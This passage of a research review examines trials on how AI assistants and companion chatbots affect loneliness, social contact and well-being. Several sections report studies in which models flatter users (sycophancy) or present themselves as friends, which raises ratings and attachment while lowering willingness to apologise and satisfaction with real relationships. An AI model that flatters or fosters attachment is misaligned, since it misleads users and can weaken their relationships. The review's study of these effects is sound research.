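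*Beyond Frequency* (2026), a survey of Chinese university students, found no association between how often they used generative AI and depressive symptoms after adjustment. Using it to search for information or translate was associated with slightly fewer symptoms. Using it for chat or companionship was associated with slightly more (a standardised coefficient of 0.039), but so was using it for help with writing (0.060) and programming (0.057). The writing and programming results more likely reflect deadline pressure, which leads students to ask for more help with their work, than a greater emotional risk from debugging code with an AI than from confiding in one.

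### Two weeks without AI

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) provided the missing comparison with no chatbot. The study randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one. Software blocked more than thirty assistants so that participants could not switch to a rival. The one-day group served as the comparison, and its short abstinence was meant to make the two groups' experience of the study more alike.

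The fourteen-day group became less lonely than the one-day group by 0.10 standard deviations, a small effect. They also reported more frequent in-person contact (0.18) and more social support (0.10). Their emotional state, broader psychological well-being and time spent working did not change significantly.

About 84% of participants said productivity was their most frequent use of ChatGPT, and only about 3% of the conversations collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the cause is displacement, meaning that a chatbot takes up time or attention that would otherwise go to people or other activities. When participants described the two weeks in their own words, 7.7% of the answers mentioned asking friends, relatives or colleagues for things they would normally ask an AI. About 42% reported little or no change in their social lives, and nearly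 as many reported an improvement.

The effect on loneliness did not depend on how much people used ChatGPT each day, which fits poorly with the 2025 trial's emphasis on heavy users. The effect was larger among people who had had their accounts for longer. Habits may settle over the years, but these people may also differ from newer users in other ways.

Two weeks after the ban ended, the gap in loneliness had grown from 0.10 to 0.16 standard deviations, but only 442 of the 625 participants answered that survey, so the increase may partly reflect who replied. Participants also knew how long they had gone without AI, and those who expected a break from technology to make them more sociable may have reported that it did. Still, random assignment makes this better evidence that ordinary use affects people's social lives than any correlation with time spent using AI.

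The result also counts against the exception that Anderson and colleagues make for tasks such as coding and looking things up. If Zhao and colleagues are right about displacement, those tasks can also have effects outside the conversation, even when every reply is correct and welcome. When a user asks the assistant instead of a colleague, both people lose a conversation.

The trial doesn't show that an assistant should send people to their colleagues. Giving up assistants ended the displacement, but participants also lost the help, and its value to them has to be weighed against a small fall in loneliness. Because the trial removed assistants altogether, it also can't show whether an assistant that behaved differently would have left people less lonely while still answering their questions.

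## Studies of companion apps over weeks and months

In the four-week trial by Fang and colleagues, participants spent about five minutes a day with a general-purpose assistant, and many discussed nothing personal. People use companion apps for company, so any effect on friendships and loneliness should be easier to find among them. Researchers have found relief straight after a chat, little lasting change in loneliness after two or three weeks with a companion, and a weak link between companion use and greater isolation and lower well-being over a year.

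### Evidence of benefit

The immediate relief from talking to a companion chatbot is not much in dispute. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (Journal of Consumer Research), De Freitas and colleagues found that these conversations make people feel less lonely in the short term. A researcher quoted in Stanford Social Innovation Review describes the relief as on par with that from human interaction. Elizabeth Dunn, a psychologist at the University of British Columbia, is warier of companions. But she too has found that people feel good and socially connected immediately after a chat, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*.

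A longer trial found benefits over six weeks. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested Flourish, a well-being app. Its chatbot, Sunnie, asks about the user's mood, talks it over and suggests an activity, such as keeping a journal or complimenting someone. They randomly assigned 486 undergraduates at three American institutions to receive the app or join a waiting list, and asked the app group to use it at least two days a week.

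By week six, the app group reported more positive mood than the other group, by about a third of a standard deviation (d = 0.33). Loneliness fell in both groups over the term, but slightly faster among students with the app, who also gained a stronger sense of belonging on campus. The groups did not differ significantly in negative mood, depression, anxiety or stress.

These results are encouraging but tentative. Six of the eight main outcomes developed significantly better with the app, with p-values between 0.02 and 0.05. A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least that large if the app did nothing. None of the six would pass a strict correction for eight tests, which requires a p-value below about 0.006. Cachia and colleagues acknowledge that, because the waiting-list group had no substitute activity, students may have responded to feeling supported or to what they thought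 the researchers wanted.

Two of the authors work for the company that makes Flourish and sit on its board. A third, De Freitas, advises the company and owns shares in it. The co-authors who recruited the students and collected the data declared no conflicts of interest.

Students used the app for only about 5 to 20 minutes a week. Cachia and colleagues suspect that loneliness fell partly because Sunnie encouraged students to do things with other people, such as expressing gratitude. If so, the trial is evidence for apps that encourage users to connect with other people, but not for apps that take the place of a friend.

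### Companions compared with word games and with people

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 adults to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. They gave the comparison group a daily task, rather than putting it on a waiting list, to separate the effect of the chatbot from the effect of having something new to do each day. Participants sent in time-stamped screenshots as proof that they had done their task, and 155 of them finished the study.

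The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, in social health (a scale that includes belonging and satisfaction with time spent with others) or in how they thought the daily task had affected their relationships. This is evidence against large effects but not small ones. With about 78 people in each group, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.45 standard deviations. Zhao and colleagues found effects of only 0.10 to 0.18 when ChatGPT users gave up AI assistants for two weeks.

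The groups did differ on days 7 and 14, when the Replika group reported a stronger desire for company and support, about 1.9 on a five-point scale compared with 1.5 in the word-game group. The gap had closed by day 21. The earlier difference counts against the idea that companions keep people at home by satisfying their need for company, since that need should then have been weaker in the Replika group.

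Guingrich and Graziano also found that people who wanted company more at the start tended to attribute more human qualities to Replika (a correlation of 0.40), and that people who did so reported larger effects on their relationships (0.52). They call this a possible cause for concern. But these participants tended to report more positive effects, and their scores on the social health scale were no different from other people's. Players who attributed a mind to their word game also reported larger effects from it (0.33), so part of the pattern may reflect how people answer questionnaires.

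In *Is a random human peer better than a highly supportive chatbot...?* (2026), Li and colleagues compared a chatbot with a human texting partner, a more demanding comparison than a word game, which isn't expected to provide company. They randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily tasks for two weeks. One group texted Sam, a chatbot instructed to listen, show empathy and act as a supportive friend. Another group texted a first-year student they didn't know, and the third wrote a one-sentence journal entry.

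404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports that loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted a peer and by about 2% among those who texted Sam, a chatbot. Journaling reduced loneliness about as much as Sam did. The amount of texting doesn't explain the difference, because students in both texting groups sent eight to ten messages a day. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that Sam eased negative mood more than journaling did, but this relief did not lead to lower loneliness by the end of the study.

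Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but the students expressed more empathy to a person than to Sam. Li suspects that people need to give support as well as receive it. The trial did not test this directly, and a fellow student differs from a chatbot in other ways. Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, notes that the student pairs had met briefly in person before texting, and that a third of these students exchanged contact details at the end. Some may have felt less lonely because they had met a possible friend.

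After the study, students were more likely to keep using the chatbot Sam than to keep journaling, although the two had left them equally lonely. A company that compared the two by retention would have preferred Sam.

The gap between 9% and 2% is an estimate of what a student gives up by texting a chatbot instead of a peer. The trial does not show how often students would choose the chatbot over a peer if they were free to do either. A student who texts Sam when no friend is awake may not be giving anything up.

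### Loneliness and chatbot use over a year

Trials that last a few weeks end before most habits have settled. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, by Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn, draws on surveys that adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Australia answered up to four times over a year. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that 2,149 people answered at least once and 979 answered every time. In each survey, 26 to 30% of respondents had used chatbots socially in the previous four months, such as for regular conversation or advice on life decisions.

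Folk and Dunn surveyed the same people repeatedly, so they could test whether isolation predicted later chatbot use as well as the reverse. Participants who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more four months later, and those who increased their use tended to feel more isolated four months later. Folk told 404 Media that the two effects were small and similar in size. He thought they suggested a feedback loop but cautioned against calling it a spiral, since something else in people's lives could cause both the isolation and the chatbot use.

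The effect of chatbot use depended on how Folk and Dunn measured loneliness. The result above comes from a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader scale of social connection, people who felt less connected still went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a later fall in connection. Dunn's explanation is that feelings of isolation come and go, while a person's general sense of connection is hard to change. One of the two tests may instead have come out significant by chance. Folk and Dunn describe the analyses as exploratory and urge caution.

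Folk and Dunn asked people about moves, breakups, new relationships and becoming a parent, which let them partly check whether such events explained the pattern. A breakup tended to precede a fall in social connection, but none of these events predicted more chatbot use. This makes it less likely that a breakup, say, caused both the loneliness and the chatting. Slower changes that the survey didn't ask about, such as worsening depression or a lapsing friendship, could still explain the pattern.

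### The displacement path

Folk and Dunn suspect that easy conversations with AI displace more rewarding ones with people. Under this displacement hypothesis, using a companion reduces the time people spend with others, and losing that time leaves them worse off. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examined both claims among adult Character.AI users in the United States. They surveyed 1,182 people, and 439 of them again about a year later.

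The team measured engagement by intensity, use for companionship and willingness to share personal matters. Intensity combined daily time with chatbots and how far they had become part of a person's routine and feelings. The team scored well-being from six statements about life satisfaction, good and bad moods, loneliness, support and belonging.

For intensity, the path runs as follows, with every quantity in standard deviations:

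1. People who were one unit more intense users at the start were 0.43 units more intense a year later.
2. At the follow-up, each extra unit of intensity went with 0.17 units less time with other people in person.
3. Each extra unit of time with people went with about 0.14 units more well-being.

Multiplying the last two figures gives the indirect effect: −0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02. The other measures of engagement gave similar results.

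| Engagement at follow-up | Link with time in person | Indirect effect on well-being | Remaining direct link with well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity | −0.17 | −0.02 | −0.06 (p = 0.074) |
| Companionship use | −0.14 | −0.02 | −0.05 (p = 0.118) |
| Self-disclosure | −0.15 | −0.02 | −0.05 (p = 0.152) |

An indirect effect of −0.02 is tiny. Through this path, someone whose use is one standard deviation above average would have well-being a fiftieth of a standard deviation lower. Zhang and colleagues separately estimated the indirect effect of initial engagement on later well-being through continued engagement, leaving out time with people, and got −0.02 to −0.03. Initial engagement had no significant direct link with well-being a year later.

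Zhang and colleagues conclude that reduced contact mainly explains the link between engagement and well-being, because the direct link was not significant once they took contact into account. But a nonsignificant link is not necessarily zero. For intensity, the estimated direct link is about three times the indirect one, so reduced contact accounts for only about a quarter of the total. If the direct link is real, something other than reduced contact explains most of the total.

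The order of events is also uncertain. The follow-up survey measured engagement, time with people and well-being at the same time, and the first survey had not asked about time with people. The results could therefore also be explained by people becoming unhappy, withdrawing from their friends and then turning to a chatbot. As a check, the team simulated engagement at points between the two surveys by blending the two measurements. The link with well-being stayed negative, but it weakened as they gave more weight to the first survey. This could mean that recent use matters most, or that unhappiness caused some of the later use.

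Nearly 63% of the original participants did not return, mostly because they had left the recruitment platform. Those who came back had started with lower well-being and less intense use. Zhang and colleagues corrected for this statistically, but the correction can't show what happened to the people who didn't return.

Each additional standard deviation of intensity at the start nearly doubled the odds that someone still used chatbots a year later. More intense users also went on to use chatbots more for companionship and disclose more to them, even after the team adjusted for how much they did both at the start.

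### Reddit users before and after Replika

In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analysed what Replika users wrote on Reddit of their own accord, rather than answers to survey questions. They found 3,451 people who had used phrases such as "my Replika", and collected their posts from the year before and the year after they first wrote in a Replika forum. They compared them with matched users from three other groups: people who discussed general chatbots such as ChatGPT, those who discussed voice assistants such as Alexa, and those who did not post about AI assistants.

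The method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change among Replika users. In an invented example, if posts expressing loneliness rose by five per thousand among Replika users and by two per thousand among their matches, the estimated effect would be three per thousand. The subtraction removes lasting differences between the groups and any trend that affected both.

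The results were mixed. After people began posting about Replika, they wrote more about other people and expressed more grief, but their language also showed more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts.

Matching cannot remove the effect of events that happen to Replika users around the time they start posting. A bereavement, for example, could lead someone both to download Replika and to write about grief. Replika also suddenly removed its erotic role-play features in February 2023, and some users grieved as if they had lost a human partner, according to *The AI Amplifier Effect* (Pang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Yuan and colleagues identified their users from posts written since January 2023, so some of the distress they found may come from losing a companion rather than from having one. That would still be an effect outside the conversation, but the remedy would be for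 developers to take more care when changing a product that people are attached to.

### How comfort and decline can both be true

An app could comfort someone every evening and still leave them lonelier after a year. In a hypothetical example, each chat lifts a user's mood by one point for an hour, but neglecting friends lowers their usual mood by 0.01 points a day. After 100 days their usual mood is one point lower, but each chat still lifts it by one point, so a rating after each chat would show a steady benefit. No study has yet tracked both the lift from each chat and usual mood in the same people for long enough to show that this happens.

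Dunn compares chatbots to potato chips, which are worth eating if someone is starving and has nothing else but shouldn't replace better food. On this view, the effect of a companion chatbot depends on what the user would otherwise have done. De Freitas and colleagues measured the comfort a chatbot provides, while Li and colleagues compared a chatbot with a person over two weeks and found that the person did more good, even though the chatbot was kinder.

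People may also feel close to a chatbot without feeling much less lonely in general. In *Self-Expansion Through AI*, Sahandi and Banks (2026) analysed a survey of 467 British and American adults who used AI socially. About three quarters named a general-purpose system such as ChatGPT as their companion. They sorted users into five profiles, ranging from people who treated the AI as an object to people who had an intimate bond with it. The profiles explained 34% of the variation in how much closeness and care people felt from the AI, but only 4% of the variation in loneliness.

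Some of that contrast follows from the method, because Sahandi and Banks built the profiles partly from feelings of connection with the AI. The small difference in loneliness was also the opposite of what the displacement hypothesis predicts. The most attached users were the least lonely, at 2.63 on a seven-point scale, and the least attached were the loneliest, at 4.05. A single survey can't show whether the bond had relieved loneliness or less lonely people had formed closer bonds.

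Using an AI can also lead people to spend more time with others. In an experiment described by the Association for Psychological Science, Dunn and her colleagues asked participants to think of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Half used AI to prepare for it, and the others used AI for something unrelated. Those who had prepared were more likely to have the conversation. Yuan and colleagues interviewed 18 companion users, some of whom described rehearsing social situations with a chatbot, though others described withdrawing from people. For the user whose partner is slow to reply, ten minutes spent working out how to raise the subject could help the relationship more than ten minutes of reassurance.

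### Users with strong and weak social ties

The same companion may affect people differently. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed Character.AI users for *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) and found that people with limited social networks who sought emotional support from companions reported lower well-being. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) is based on this survey.

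Displacement alone does not easily explain this, because a chatbot can take over far more hours from people who see friends every day than from people with few friends. Perhaps each remaining contact matters more to someone who has only two or three. But the survey measured everything at one time, so distress may instead have led isolated people to seek support from a chatbot.

How much people use a companion may matter less than their circumstances. *The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship*, by Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes, surveyed 404 regular users and built a statistical model that explained about half the variation in their loneliness. The amount of use did not directly predict loneliness, but personality, the size of their social network and problematic use did. The direction of causation is again unclear, particularly for problematic use, because loneliness could easily encourage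 it.

Pang and colleagues offer a more specific account, based on interviews with 30 people in romantic relationships with AI, recruited from a Chinese-language online community. They propose that a companion amplifies the emotional state a user brings to it, because it adapts to the user and offers little resistance. Someone recovering their confidence may gain more of it, and someone withdrawing may withdraw further. If this is right, a trial should show larger benefits among people who start out well and smaller benefits, or harm, among people who start out badly. Cachia and colleagues looked for such differences in the Flourish trial and found no significant ones. However, Flourish is built to steer users towards other people, and a trial of 486 students could easily miss a modest difference.

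The studies have included few people with severe loneliness. Most of the students in the trial by Li and colleagues were only mildly lonely and had classmates around them. Dunn thinks AI companions could be valuable to more isolated people, such as some of the elderly, but she worries that the loneliest could become more isolated. She says nobody yet knows which is the case.

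## Trials that vary how the assistant behaves

Zhao and colleagues took AI assistants away from people, but since 2025 several teams have given comparable groups different versions of an assistant, varying how friendly, agreeable or personalised it was. This let them compare what people thought of the assistant during the chat with how those people were doing later.

### Setting the dose of friendliness

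*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) examines relationship-seeking behaviour, in which a model presents itself as a friend. Such a model claims to have feelings and experiences, shares things about itself and expresses a personal interest in the user. Most of the team worked at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body.

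They controlled this behaviour with a steering vector. Each layer of a language model represents text as long lists of numbers, called activations. A steering vector is another list of the same length. Adding it to the activations at one layer shifts the model's replies in a chosen direction.

To make the vector, the team had language models write about 16,000 examples, each pairing a relationship-seeking reply with a relationship-avoiding one. They left the model itself unchanged and trained only the vector, v. Adding v made the relationship-seeking reply more likely, and subtracting it made the other one more likely. During the trial, they replaced the activations h at one layer of Llama-3.1-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, with

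h + m·v,

where m was −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. At 0 the model behaves as usual, and at 1 it gets the full dose of friendliness. In a calibration study with 297 people, the model seemed steadily more relationship-seeking as m rose, with little loss of coherence.

The team steered the model because users can persuade it to abandon a written instruction to be friendly or formal, though such an instruction would have been simpler. The team also simulated users who asked the model to change its manner halfway through a chat. Models with written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while a strongly steered model shifted by less than 0.25. Participants in the trial therefore couldn't easily make their version of the model behave like another participant's.

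The vector changed the model's sycophancy as well as its friendliness. The model's score on a sycophancy test rose from 37% at m = −1.5 to 89% at m = 1.5, a somewhat wider range of settings than the trial used. Some of the effects below may come from flattery rather than friendliness.

The main trial enrolled 2,028 adults in the UK, who talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The team randomly assigned each person a value of m and either personal topics or debates about UK policy. They also randomised whether the model remembered earlier conversations, but this made little difference to most results. A separate group of 1,506 people talked to the model once and answered questions again roughly a month later.

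### Fading appeal and growing attachment

The main comparison is between the two friendlier versions (m above 0) and the two colder ones (m below 0).

| Measure | When the team asked | Friendlier minus colder versions |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the model was (0 to 100) | After each chat | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was (0 to 100) | After each chat | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was (0 to 100) | After each chat | +0.2, not significant |
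| Sadness that the week's chats were over (0 to 100) | Each Friday | +6.0 |
| Feeling understood by the model (0 to 100) | Each Friday | +10.3 |
| Emotional health, from depression, anxiety and well-being scales | Before and after the month | 0.00 standard deviations |
| Social health, from loneliness and social connection scales | Before and after the month | +0.04 standard deviations, not significant |

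The friendlier versions' advantage in engagement shrank over the month, which the averages don't show. In the first session, people found them 11 points more engaging than the colder versions, but by the twentieth session the difference was 4 points. The friendlier versions became slightly less engaging with each chat, and the colder ones became more engaging by about the same amount.

Preference training usually relies on judgements of a single exchange, when friendliness appeals to users most. If a developer asked users again after a month, they would still prefer the friendlier version, but by a much smaller margin. The developer could correct for this by using the later rating, without collecting any information about users' lives.

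Attachment, by contrast, increased. Each Friday, participants rated how far they agreed that they felt sad the week's conversations were over, a measure the team calls separation distress. It rose by about two points a week on average, and faster with the friendlier versions. Most of the rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access. The feeling of being understood declined in all groups, and fastest with the friendlier versions.

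Kirk and colleagues interpret this as a split between "wanting" and "liking", a distinction from addiction research. People also miss good colleagues, so sadness at an ending is not a harm in itself, but the team finds it worrying here because participants' lives hadn't improved to match. The friendlier versions lifted mood slightly more after each chat, but this effect shrank over the month, and emotional health ended up the same.

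That null result is fairly precise. The 95% confidence interval for emotional health runs from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, so friendliness probably made almost no difference to the average person over four weeks. Like the trial by Fang and colleagues, though, this one had no comparable group without a chatbot.

Averages can also miss a minority who respond badly. When the team sorted people by their individual trends, 23% had come to like the model less while growing sadder about stopping using it. For every 23 people who got a friendlier version instead of a colder one, about one more person showed this pattern. For friendlier versions combined with personal topics, it was one more person in every 11. But the pattern is based only on the direction of two trends, so someone can show it without losing sleep, friends or money.

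A test of behaviour gave weaker support. At the end, participants could spend some of their own time saying goodbye to the model, and 44% did. They were about as likely to do so with the friendlier versions as with the colder ones. People also seemed to dislike a very cold goodbye. Of those with the coldest version, 15.8% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2 to 3.5% of the others. Making an assistant as impersonal as possible might itself cause some distress.

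Engagement and attachment both peaked at a moderate dose, m = 0.5, and were lower at the full dose. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking had increased, with the typical 2025 model at about m = 0.28. One would expect this if developers were training on early ratings and had not yet reached the peak, though companies may have made their models friendlier for other reasons.

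People who discussed personal matters every day also ended the month with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who debated policy. Compared with people who had talked to the model only once, the personal group had not declined, while the policy group had improved a little. The team suggests that people who had personal chats missed a benefit they could have had from something else. The comparison with the single-chat group is weaker evidence than the rest because people were not randomly assigned to the studies.

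### Sycophancy and the willingness to apologise

Sycophancy could affect users' dealings with other people more directly than relationship-seeking, which mostly concerns how a model presents itself, because it concerns what the model tells users about their own conduct. Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested for this effect in three experiments with 2,405 people, published in Science as *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026).

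In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma from a Reddit forum whose readers had judged the person who posted it to be in the wrong. They read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their actions in that dilemma. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives in an eight-turn chat. The sycophantic model in that chat endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do.

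Sycophantic replies made people less willing to apologise, try to improve the situation or change their own behaviour. Willingness fell by 28% and 21% in the imagined dilemmas and by 10% in the live chat. When participants wrote to the other person, 50% of those in the sycophantic condition apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest.

Participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15% higher in quality and said they were 13% more likely to come back with similar questions. Annotators with the same tastes would mark the sycophantic reply as "chosen", and preference training would make such replies more common.

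One of the experiments also varied who had supposedly written the reply. People trusted it more if they thought it came from a person, but sycophancy affected their judgement about equally either way. New York's rule that companion apps must remind users they are not talking to a human might therefore do little to reduce that effect.

Cheng and colleagues had no neutral version to compare with, because readers often took neutral replies as approval. Some of the gap may therefore come from criticism making people more contrite, rather than from flattery making them less so. In the live chat, the most realistic of the three experiments, participants discussed their own conflicts, and nobody had established who was in the wrong. An apology from someone who did nothing wrong isn't clearly an improvement. The team also measured intentions right after the chat, so the experiments can't show whether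 anyone went on to repair a relationship.

### Three weeks of sycophantic advice

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) followed people for longer and included a neutral version. They randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot built on GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. For the neutral version, a second pass removed any validating language from the model's reply.

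Participants who used a chatbot had 12 conversations with it over three weeks, each on a personal topic they chose from a list. The team wrote the list so that the chatbot's agreement could do harm. In each case, the user had done or was considering something possibly unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Everyday conversations are often less risky, so ordinary use may have smaller effects.

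The sycophantic version did best in the chat. Compared with users of the neutral version, its users felt better after each conversation, found it more helpful, felt more understood and were more willing to act on its advice. They also felt increasingly understood over the three weeks, although the chatbot kept no memory between conversations.

Outside the chat, however, people with the sycophantic version were slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions, rating them 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for the neutral version (d = 0.20). Time spent with other people did not differ between the groups, so the lower satisfaction is not explained by displacement of that time, which a survey of Character.AI users linked to lower well-being.

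Ibrahim and colleagues think that feeling easily understood by a chatbot makes human company look worse by comparison. With the neutral version, participants felt 0.56 points more understood by people than by the chatbot. With the sycophantic version, the difference was 0.13 points, and this narrower gap statistically accounted for about 41% of the effect on satisfaction. But the team did not assign the gap at random, so a disappointing week with friends could have both narrowed it and lowered satisfaction.

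A separate experiment supports their explanation. After one conversation about a personal problem, 592 people said what they expected from discussing the same problem with someone close to them. Those who had talked to a sycophantic chatbot expected to need more effort to be understood (d = 0.18) and were more likely to feel they had already talked about the problem enough (d = 0.26). For the user whose partner is slow to reply, reassurance from an assistant could make the awkward conversation with the partner seem harder and less necessary.

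The satisfaction result calls for caution because the team preregistered satisfaction as an exploratory outcome, not as one of their four primary ones. The sycophantic and neutral groups did not differ significantly on three of the primary outcomes: how understood people felt by others, their intellectual humility, and how favourably they rated themselves. On the fourth, people with the sycophantic version had a weaker preference for human advice over the chatbot's (d = 0.19). The satisfaction result remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but it needs to be replicated in a trial with satisfaction as the main outcome.

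It is also unclear whether the sycophantic version lowered people's satisfaction or the neutral one raised it, because the group with no chatbot answered only the first and last surveys, not the weekly ones that tracked satisfaction. This doesn't matter for choosing between the two versions, but it does matter for judging whether sycophantic advice is worse than none.

Ibrahim and colleagues looked for people who might be especially susceptible and found no sign that weak social networks made the primary effects larger. If that finding holds, a developer couldn't deal with the problem by protecting only isolated users.

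### Which version people choose

Ibrahim and colleagues had another 500 people try all three versions without labels to see which they would choose. After three turns with each, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say its advice was the most useful.

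This choice closely resembles the comparisons used in preference training, except that people compare whole conversations instead of single replies. A developer who followed the majority would release the sycophantic version, which left people slightly less satisfied with their social lives in the three-week trial. But the two studies had different participants, so there is no evidence that the people who chose that version are the ones it would harm.

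People don't always want more agreement. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports a large experiment comparing an ordinary chatbot with one instructed to be more sycophantic. Participants found the more sycophantic one less useful and less enjoyable. The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, about as much as the average of 54 other models, so Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that current models may be close to the level of sycophancy people like best.

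This fits the results on friendliness, which also appealed most at a moderate dose. Training on people's ratings might therefore push a model only to a moderate level of flattery or warmth, which would be reassuring about extremes. Attachment would remain a concern, because it peaked at the same moderate dose as engagement in the trial by Kirk and colleagues.

### Advice that people act on

An assistant can affect a user's life only if the user acts or thinks differently after the chat. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) measured how often people act on a chatbot's suggestions. They recruited 2,302 UK adults for a single 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o, and about 95% returned to answer follow-up questions two to three weeks later.

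Most participants talked about a problem with their health, career or relationships. The team tested eight versions of the model's instructions, which varied whether it should emphasise safety, give concrete advice, and use personal information about the participant. A ninth group talked about a hobby, so that the team could separate the effect of advice on a problem from that of a pleasant chat.

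At the follow-up, 75.6% of people who had discussed a problem with the chatbot said they had followed its advice, compared with 59.5% in the hobby group, where the chatbot had also made suggestions. People didn't seem much more cautious when more was at stake, since over 60% said they had followed even the advice with the largest potential consequences. These figures depend on people's memory and honesty, and some may have wanted to seem cooperative.

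The advice brought no lasting gain in well-being over a chat about hobbies. Immediately afterwards, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than the hobby group, by 0.09 on a combined score from ten questionnaires. By the follow-up, the difference was 0.02, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.04. Discussing a problem can be unpleasant even when it is useful, so ratings collected straight after a chat may also understate the value of some conversations.

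People who followed the advice improved more than those who didn't, but this was just as true for advice about a hobby. Perhaps acting on almost any suggestion makes people feel a little better, or perhaps those who were ready to change something would have felt better anyway. Luettgau and colleagues could not randomly assign people to follow advice, so they can't tell these explanations apart.

These results show why it matters which outside effect a developer counts. GPT-4o was a success if judged by the share of people who acted on its advice, but it did no better than small talk on well-being a few weeks later. Neither figure measures whether the advice was right. Someone who followed a sensible suggestion to see a doctor may have gained a lot without feeling happier two weeks later.

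When the model had personal information, 77.7% of people followed the advice, compared with 73.6% when it didn't. Well-being at the follow-up was also slightly higher with personal information, but no higher than in the hobby group.

In *Tailored to you* (2026), Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues from Google DeepMind examined personalisation over five days. They analysed data from 992 people who discussed a relationship topic with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day. One version of the chatbot remembered earlier conversations, another had a summary of a questionnaire the person had filled in, and the third had no personal information.

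In this trial, personalisation made people less receptive to advice after the first session, by 0.35 to 0.41 standard deviations. The version with memory had nothing stored on the first day, so the effect may have come from the instructions to personalise rather than from remembered information. The difference had narrowed considerably by the fifth day.

Participants felt closer to the chatbot and found it more useful as the days went by, and personalisation changed neither trend. Comfort with asking other people for advice fell among participants whose chatbot had memory or no personal information, but not among those whose chatbot had the questionnaire. The questionnaire group ended up more comfortable asking experts than the group without personalisation (d = 0.29). The difference in comfort with asking friends was similar in size but not quite significant.

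Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot working from a questionnaire feels more like a machine, so people are less inclined to treat it as a substitute for a human adviser. They did not test that explanation. Everyone used a chatbot, so something else about the five days could have caused the fall in the other groups. If the difference is real, two versions of a chatbot can look the same to a developer who asks only about closeness and usefulness, but have different effects on whom people turn to.

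### The size of the harm

Across these trials, the version of the assistant that people liked best in the chat was not reliably the one that served them best outside it. The strongest evidence is that more appealing versions brought no matching benefit. Kirk and colleagues found that such versions did not improve emotional or social health more than less appealing ones, and their trial of nearly 2,000 people was large enough to detect quite a small gain. The evidence that more appealing versions do worse is weaker, and depends mainly on people's intentions in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues and on the exploratory result for social satisfaction.

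None of the trials found large harm to the average user. The loss of social satisfaction was 0.20 standard deviations, about the same size as the gain in personal contact when Zhao and colleagues took assistants away. In Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, people felt better after each chat with the sycophantic version, but its effect on their emotional well-being did not differ from that of the other two versions. Luettgau and colleagues also looked for individuals whose mental health had got worse. About 6 to 8% of people in each group had moved into the clinical range for depression or anxiety, or had clearly deteriorated, with similar rates whether they had discussed a problem or a hobby.

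Sycophantic advice can even be better than no advice. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 1,500 people to make decisions such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to a more sycophantic one.

The ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, yet it moved choices away from that leaning by 0.22 standard deviations, compared with deciding alone. It apparently raised enough points that people had overlooked to outweigh its bias. On questions with a correct answer, accuracy improved by 0.12 standard deviations. Even the more sycophantic chatbot did not make choices significantly more extreme than they were without a chat. Of 249 researchers the team surveyed, 82% had predicted that the ordinary chatbot would push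 people further the way they were leaning.

Investing is very different from a quarrel with a partner, where the user may badly want to be right and the chatbot gets only one side of the story. The experiment still reveals a gap in the research on conflicts. Cheng and colleagues compared a flattering chatbot only with a critical one, so participants who used the flattering one might have been just as unwilling to apologise if they had talked to nobody.

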